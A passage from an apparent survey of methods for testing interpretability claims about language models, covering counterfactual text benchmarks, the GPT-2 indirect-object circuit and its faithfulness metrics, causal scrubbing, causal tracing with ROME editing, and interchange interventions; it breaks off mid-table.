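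### Grading explanations against edited reviews

Many explanation methods are meant to estimate concept effects without any rewriting, for example from the model's internal representations. Testing them requires texts for which the effect is known. To create such texts, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other people then labelled every text for each of the four aspects, and five gave it an overall star rating.

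The measured effect for a pair of reviews is the difference between the model's outputs for them:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Here f gives the model's probability for each star rating. An explanation method is given only the original review and predicts this difference. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured differences. Abraham and colleagues used three distances: one compares the direction of the effect, one its size, and one both.

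On average, changing the food from bad to good raised human readers' ratings by 1.84 stars and a BERT classifier's ratings by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42. An explanation that correctly described how much service affects the readers' ratings would therefore understate how much it affects the classifier's.

Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods, including TCAV, against a simple baseline. To predict the effect of better food, the baseline finds another review with good food and the same labels for everything else, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. No method clearly beat it, and only two matched it on any of the three distances. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline was given the change to predict and used predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and several others had neither.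 Still, a developer who has labelled texts could use the baseline just as easily.

### Texts generated from a causal model

CEBaB's reviews are short and cover only four concepts, and its counterfactuals depend on how crowdworkers choose to edit the reviews. Its main successor, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), generates texts from a structural causal model that the researchers wrote themselves. Its three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about their work, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants.

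In the nurse dataset, for example, the department is a number from 0 to 3 that depends on gender G, race and a random term ε. For an African American nurse, whose race has the value 0, the rule is

department = round(0.5 G + 0.4 + ε)

For example, a male nurse (G = 1) with ε = 0.8 has a sum of 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To generate the counterfactual, the researchers keep ε at 0.8 and set G to 0. The sum is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the same nurse, as a woman, works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes an interview from each set of values, using the same template and background facts, with random sampling turned off.

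Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models, three of them trained on the generated texts. The error distance below is the average of CEBaB's three distances. The last column shows how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes, which guessing would do about half the time.

| Method | How it finds the counterfactual | Error distance | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
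| FT Match | most similar texts, according to a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| ConVecs | texts with the most similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Approx | texts with the same predicted concepts (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 69% |
| ST Match | most similar texts, according to a general sentence model | 0.49 | 65% |
| PT Match | most similar texts, according to a model without task training | 0.51 | 64% |
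| Rewriting | a language model edits the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| LEACE | erases the concept from the internal representation (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 46% |

The first five methods search for existing texts that have the new concept value. FT Match leads most clearly when it explains a model much like the one it uses for matching, where its error is 0.16. When it explains GPT-4o, its error is 0.48, compared with 0.53 for CEBaB's baseline.

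Rewriting ranks near the bottom, although it beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people made the CEBaB texts. They say that people and language models both change as few words as possible, so a language model does well when the reference is a human edit.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In the nurse example, the reference effect of gender includes the move to another department, much as the effect of age can include grey hair in the framework of Bjøru and colleagues. A rewrite that changes only the nurse's gender measures the direct effect, and *LIBERTy* counts the difference as an error. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the reported numbers, telling the rewriter to let such consequences vary did slightly worse than telling it to keep every other concept fixed. But the rewriter had to infer the consequences without access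 to the rules that generated the data. It was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

A developer who asks whether a reward model rewards flattery itself needs the direct effect, so the low rank of rewriting in *LIBERTy* is weak evidence against RATE. The ranking matters more to someone who wants to know how a model's outputs would differ for a population in which a concept and its consequences had both changed.

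### Changing one attribute at a time

Some attributes of a text can't be changed without changing others. A more helpful answer has to differ in content, so "helpfulness" here means whatever the rewriter is instructed to change, and any such definition is partly subjective. Other attributes don't apply to every text. For example, Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

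Changing even a suitable attribute tends to change others. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the base answer lists three benefits of exercise. The version meant only to be wordier also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, and the flattering version of a similar answer drops its reference to research. If a reward model scores the wordier answer higher, it may be rewarding the added facts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and that a language model trained to exploit only length or only flattery also came to use more of the other.

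Some researchers therefore filter the rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026) tells the rewriter to keep every fact, number and name, and accepts a pair only if it meets limits on features such as length and word overlap. These limits catch large changes but can miss a single word that alters a claim. A language model used as the checker can miss such changes too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four language models judged passages in which an edit had changed the meaning, for example by replacing "often" with "always". They approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. With a checklist, three of the four approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

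Human checks are a good way to confirm that the intended change happened. In CEBaB, the majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits. For *LIBERTy*, 13 people checked samples and found 94% of the specified concept values in the texts, though only 85% in the job applications. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how believable they were as two versions of the same text.

These figures give much less evidence about unintended changes. CEBaB's labellers checked all four aspects, but nobody labelled the reviews for length or tone, and many edits replaced a large part of the text. A believable pair can still differ in unintended ways that affect the score. In one *LIBERTy* pair, the male nurse has a name and the female nurse has none. People may also disagree about what counts as a change. Annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) agreed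 that rewriting seldom altered the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which claims it had altered.

A reader who approves a rewrite may overlook the kind of difference that RATE corrects for. Fixing a few typos, for example, looks harmless but can change the score more than the attribute does. RATE's double rewrite removes such differences when they are the same in both directions. Human readers are more useful for finding differences that occur in only one direction, such as extra facts in a wordier answer. To find these, they need to see the two rewrites side by side and list every difference, without being told which attribute was supposed to change.

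## Testing a claimed circuit in GPT-2

Rewriting a text can show which of its qualities a model responds to, but not which parts of the model produce the response. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit, a small set of components inside a language model, produces some behaviour. Before others use that claim to predict the model's mistakes, or to change the behaviour by editing only those components, they need to know whether those components produce the behaviour and whether any others do too.

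The best-studied claim of this kind concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it completes sentences about one person giving something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they named the task indirect object identification.

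### How the circuit works

The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's ("Mary" minus "John" in this example). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences generated from templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but a third word can still score higher than both. The right name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%.

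GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers looked for the heads that matter by working backwards from the output, with a technique they call path patching:

1. Run the model on a sentence from the task, and on a matching sentence that contains three different names.
2. Replace one head's output with its output from the three-name sentence, but only where it feeds directly into the final scores.
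3. Keep the heads whose replacement changes the logit difference most.
4. Look for the earlier heads that feed into those heads, and repeat.

They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeated name |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record beside each word which word came before it |
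| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

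In one especially convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted the reverse.

The circuit contains only attention heads. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes each word separately, and the researchers left all the MLPs running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The claim is therefore that these heads perform the task in combination with the MLPs, whose role the researchers left for later work.

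### Sufficient or necessary

Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. When testing a whole circuit, the experimenter also chooses whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the four combinations.

| Starting run | Change | Result if the claim is right | Tests |
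|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Corrupt the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Normal | Corrupt everything else | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than copying the states of the circuit's heads from a normal run. Those copied states already depend on computation in the rest of the network, so a circuit can pass the second test even if it leaves out most of the mechanism. For example, restoring only the name mover heads doesn't test how they find the right name.

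Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose output = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Someone who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them. Someone who starts from a run where both are 0 and restores one at a time would find that either is sufficient.

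When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads took over much of the copying. The negative name movers also lowered the right name's score less than before, and one of them began to raise it. They suspect that the model compensates this way because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

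The name movers are therefore not necessary for the behaviour, even though they do most of the copying in an ordinary run. Calling them *the* mechanism because patching them changes the output would ignore the heads that can replace them. It would also be a rung mismatch of the kind that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises.

### Three criteria for a circuit

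Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, all based on F(C), the average logit difference that remains after knocking out every head outside the circuit C. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output over three-name sentences from the same template. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about the particular names.

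Write M for the full model and C∖K for the circuit without the heads in K. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The max example shows why faithfulness is not enough. A circuit that contains only a gives the same output as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we remove a, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1. The circuit {a, b} is complete. It is also minimal, because once b is gone, removing a changes the output from 1 to 0.

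On the faithfulness test, the GPT-2 circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference differed from the full model's by only about 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have been the better one, even though it leaves out half of the heads they had found.

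Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, but the 13-head circuit did not. They then searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps between circuit and model of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56. The two circuits did about equally badly in this search.

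Every head passed the minimality test, but the standard was low. A head needed to change the logit difference by only 1% of its original value, and the researchers could choose a different set of other heads, K, to remove when testing each one. The result shows that each head can matter when certain others are missing, but not that it matters in an ordinary run.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone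 could have found such passages without the circuit.

These results justify using the circuit to identify which heads carry the names in sentences of this kind. But the completeness gaps are large, so the circuit may not reliably predict what the model will do when some of the heads are disabled.

### Causal scrubbing

A knockout tests which components matter, but not what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both, by turning a hypothesis into a list of replacements that should make no difference:

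1. State what each component computes and which facts about the input it depends on.
2. For each component, find other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent because those facts are the same.
3. Replace the component's activation with its activation from a random equivalent input. If the hypothesis says the component is irrelevant, any input will do.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour survives.

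The usual measure is the share of the loss recovered. The loss is a number that is high when a model predicts badly, and the baseline is a scrambled model that keeps none of the behaviour:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

If the original loss is 2, the baseline loss is 6 and the scrubbed loss is 3, the hypothesis recovers 75%.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of the same kind to test their hypothesis that the output of the duplicate token and induction heads encodes where the repeated name first appeared, not what the name is. If so, swapping this output between sentences with different names in the same positions should have little effect. The swap had less than 8% of the effect of corrupting the S-inhibition heads, while swapping in output that encoded the wrong position had at least 88% of that effect.

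Causal scrubbing can still accept wrong hypotheses. It tests claims that something makes no difference, so a hypothesis that makes few such claims is hard to refute. In the extreme case, the hypothesis is that every component depends on every detail of the input. The only equivalent input is then the input itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis recovers 100%. For the same reason, adding irrelevant components to a circuit does not lower the percentage recovered.

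A wrong hypothesis can also pass if the test inputs are too similar. Suppose a and b both copy an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output is max(a, b), and the hypothesis says that b is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces b's value with the one it takes on a randomly chosen input. In a quarter of cases, the true input is 0 and b receives a 1, so the output is wrong and the hypothesis fails. If every test input were 1, the hypothesis would pass. Always setting b to 0 instead of scrubbing it would never expose the error.

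Averages can also hide errors. Suppose the logit difference is 3 + a, where a is +2 in half of the sentences and −2 in the rest, but the hypothesis is that a has no effect. Swapping the values of a between random sentences still leaves half of the differences at 5 and half at 1. The average difference therefore stays at 3, and the average of any loss that depends only on this difference doesn't change either. Comparing the outputs sentence by sentence would reveal the error.

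The computation required is a further obstacle. In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis about a circuit, but it is not a statistical hypothesis test because it has no null hypothesis or threshold for rejection. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. One, which completes the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. But two of the six could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched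 the model.

### One circuit, many scores

The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method:

- Wang's team described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but knocked out whole heads. Knocking out connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original claim.
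- Replacing outputs with those from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Knocking out heads at every word, and not only at the words the circuit doesn't cover, also gave lower scores.
- Using more sentences to compute the averages gave higher scores.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first; dividing first gave substantially higher scores. Dividing first also gives enormous weight to sentences on which the model barely prefers either name, some of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

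Scores varied widely between sentences even without these outliers. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on many individual sentences.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods test different things. Zeros also remove the information that a name should come next, which averages keep. So Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and averages for someone who only wants to know how the model picks the right name.

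They show the same thing in tiny networks whose algorithm is known because a program was compiled into the weights. One network computes the share of letters so far that are "x", which requires each letter's position. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping activations between inputs preserves them, while setting activations to zero destroys them. The replacement value therefore determines whether the connection that carries the positions belongs to the "true" circuit. An earlier study had used zeros to define the true circuit and swaps to search for it, and its three search algorithms all seemed to make mistakes. When the definition and the search both used swaps, and all three algorithms tested connections instead of whole components, each found the circuit perfectly.

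A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement value, the parts replaced and the method of averaging. Reporting these choices does not justify every difference between scores, because some choices, such as the number of sentences averaged, have nothing to do with the question being asked.

### Random networks and rival circuits

A high score may also reflect how easy it is to find some circuit that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its comparison with randomised networks into a significance test. Run the same analysis on B randomised copies, count how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

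p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. When the paper applied the test to probes on the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies.

The paper's evidence that circuit searches also find explanations in random networks comes from exhaustive searches of toy networks. Searching a randomised network would be a less useful control for GPT-2 small, because a fully randomised copy has no tendency to prefer "Mary" and so has no behaviour for a circuit to recover. Two better controls would be a random circuit in the trained model, of the same size as the claimed one, and a copy of the model with only one block of layers randomised.

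Trained networks have a related problem, because many circuits can fit the same behaviour. In the small XOR network from the first section, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 valid ways. Across such networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

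The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement. In the max example, {a}, {b} and {a, b} would count as three circuits, although everyone who found them would soon agree on what the model does. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right outputs after the researchers deleted everything outside it.

Stricter tests can rule out some candidate circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a version of the max example in which a and b both copy the input. Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between {a} and {b}, because they are equally small and play identical roles. If a researcher sets a to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit {b} predicts 0. Only {a, b} correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so a researcher should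 report every circuit the tests have not ruled out.

### Benchmarks for circuit methods

If scores depend this much on method, comparing tools from different papers is difficult. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, standardises the tasks, replacement inputs and scoring. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

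One track of the benchmark tests methods that search for circuits. Its faithfulness score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A method must propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. For the model with a known circuit, the score instead measures how well the method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

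The table shows some of the results for indirect object identification.

| Method | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen-2.5 (distance) | Llama-3.1 (distance) | Known circuit (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Same, replacing with averages | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
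| Gradient estimate in several steps | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The gradient methods estimate the effect of patching each connection without a separate model run for each. The version with several steps did best across all the tasks. Most methods easily beat random circuits, so the scores measure something real about the trained models.

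Patching each connection in turn measures exactly the effects that the gradient methods only estimate, yet it did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once, as the max example shows.

The two kinds of score also give conflicting results. Replacing activations with averages gave a poor distance score on GPT-2 but one of the best rankings on the known circuit. The distance score is computed by replacing activations with those from another input, so it favours methods that search using the same kind of replacement.

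The other track evaluates methods for finding where a model represents one variable of a proposed algorithm, using a test from causal abstraction, which the next section covers. A method that learns directions from labelled examples did best. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, swapping activations along these directions between runs of Gemma-2 had the predicted effect 79% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 56% for individual neurons and 48% for the features of sparse autoencoders. No method convincingly located the carried digit in addition, and the results for Gemma-2 on that task were no better than chance.

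The GPT-2 circuit is so well known that it makes a poor test for newer tools. Researchers now use AI agents to find circuits, and an agent that appears to rediscover this one may just be recalling it from training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the circuit, with its groups and individual head numbers. A fairer test would use a behaviour that nobody has published on.

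### Results that survive early stopping

Even with a fixed method, a score is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Researchers also tend to check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

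The method starts by defining the claim. The researcher states which inputs it covers and which interventions, with the probability of each. Together they form the population over which the score is an average. For a patching experiment, the score on one pair of sentences is

Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_normal − g_corrupted)

where g is the logit difference in each run. Asiaee counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1, because the guarantees need a score with known limits. The quantity to estimate is μ, the average of Δ over the population.

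An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the true average at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence has a 95% chance of covering it at every sample size at once, so the researcher may stop at any time. The simplest version splits the 5% risk of error over all possible sample sizes, allowing an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at sample size n, where δ = 0.05. These probabilities add up to δ. The resulting interval is wider than an ordinary one. After 2,000 runs, it extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.

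A better version imagines a gambler for each candidate value m of the average. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will differ from m:

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Δ₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Δₙ − m))

Each stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes every m for which the capital has reached 20. When the scores vary little, the interval excludes wrong values quickly. For the GPT-2 circuits, the margin after 2,000 runs was only about 0.005.

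Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification. The circuits' estimated recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The gambling method needed 102 runs to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90%, and 357 runs to certify 95%. The simpler method needed 1,875 runs for 90% and could not certify 95% within the limit of 2,000.

The researcher may also concentrate on interventions where the circuit seems likely to fail, as long as they weight each score to correct for the changed sampling probabilities. In tests on an image classifier, however, a typical run that focused on past failures needed 3,800 interventions to certify a fidelity of 90%, compared with 1,217 for plain random sampling.

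The certificate holds only for the stated population. One compressed version of the same classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 56% of the time. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the first would be misleading.

Capping scores at 100% can also hide errors. A circuit that recovers 100% on half of the sentences and 180% on the rest would get a perfect average, although it exaggerates the model's preference half the time. This could happen in practice, since Miller and colleagues found many scores above 100% under some methods.

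The three name mover heads illustrate that a score can be measured precisely without adequately testing the claimed circuit. Restoring them alone recovered an estimated 96.4%, and 840 runs were enough to certify at least 95%. Yet the model loses only 5% of its logit difference when all three are removed. The restoration test copies in states that the rest of the network has already computed, so the three heads pass without the 23 others that Wang's team needed to explain the behaviour. Asiaee doesn't claim to solve this problem. The intervals show how accurately someone has measured a score, but the researcher must still choose a score that tests the claim.

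## Testing where a language model stores a fact or concept

A developer may want to correct an outdated fact in a language model, or make the model more truthful, without retraining all of it. An explanation that locates the fact or trait in a particular layer seems to show where to intervene.

Editing one part of a model can change its output even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. Suppose a model's output is a + b, where a holds the stored value 3 and b is always 0. Someone who wants the output to be 7 can set a to 7 or b to 4. Both edits work, although only a stores the value. Changing the right part can also have little effect, as when GPT-2's backup heads took over from the name mover heads.

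### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. Run the model normally and save its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input values for "Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
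3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state (one layer at one position in the sentence), and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

TE = p(normal) − p(noisy)

IE = p(restored) − p(noisy)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most effective single state recovered 8.7 points. That state was in layer 15, at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the subject's name. Restoring only the MLP's contribution around there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States just before the answer also had large effects, which is unsurprising.

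A restored state also includes what earlier layers computed, so a large effect does not show that this layer's weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restorations while holding the later MLPs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

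### Rewriting the fact

To test this hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. The activations that represent a subject are the key k, and the output Wk is the value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. ROME replaces one value:

1. Average the activations at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random lead-in texts. This gives the key k*.
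2. Search for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes a sentence such as "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C describes how the parts of a key vary together in ordinary text, and using it helps limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*.

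For example, let C be the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), and suppose the edit must raise the output from 2 to 5. The edit adds 3 to the first entry of W. The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for a subject with the key (0.5, 0.9) rises by 1.5. Side effects are therefore most likely for subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

The researchers tested this with CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer the higher probability across 7,500 edits. For similar subjects, the desired answer is the original one, because the edit should not affect them.

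| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The edits worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where causal tracing had also found large effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

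### Does tracing show where to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer is best for editing it. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, completed correctly. Many of these had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

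For each fact, the researchers edited one layer at a time and measured success as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. Knowing which layer someone had edited explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

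Part of the reason may be that there was little variation in success to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so a poor choice of layer could do little harm. But the result also held when the researchers measured success on paraphrases or by the effects on similar subjects.

They then tried four other tasks that might fit tracing better: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer from the noisy run, and making it give the right answer despite the noise. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Even in the last task, which closely resembles tracing, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

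These results are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size. They also mean that a successful edit does not confirm a trace. The traces may still correctly show where information passes through the model. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

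### Optimised edits at random places

The same problem arises with traits. In earlier work on truthfulness, researchers trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B and picked the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this edit and compared it with the same kind of edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by probing worked far better, which looked like good evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

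However, the added directions came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe may also have received a noisy direction. This could have biased the comparison against the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edits on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers to make the true answers more probable. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

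With these better edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the set chosen by probing, and both did about as well as applying the same training to every head. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of them matched the results of training every head, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Truthfulness may still be easier to read from the probed heads than from others. Editing the probed heads gave slightly better results when the model scored fixed answers instead of writing its own. An edit trained on thousands of answers may also add a behaviour rather than change something already stored there. This is one reason a successful edit is weak evidence of location, and a single clear counterexample is enough to show that it is weak.

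Comparing the chosen place with random places is a good control only if the edits at both are equally good. A developer who just wants more truthful answers can use whichever edit works best, wherever it is. But location matters to someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching 16 heads, because the model's behaviour could change through other heads.

### Swapping a variable in an algorithm and a network

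Interchange interventions test a more detailed claim than where a fact is stored. The explanation is a simple algorithm, with each variable assigned to a part of the network. The experimenter changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal description that predicts the effects of these interventions.

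Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. The test uses two inputs:

1. Run both the algorithm and the network on the source input (4, 6, 9), where S is 10.
2. Run both on the base input (1, 2, 3), where S is 3, but replace S with its value from the source.
3. In the algorithm, this means setting S to 10, which gives 10 + 3 = 13.
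4. In the network, it means copying in the activations of the chosen neurons from the source run. The hypothesis predicts that the network will also output 13.

Other outputs would suggest what else the neurons might hold.

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
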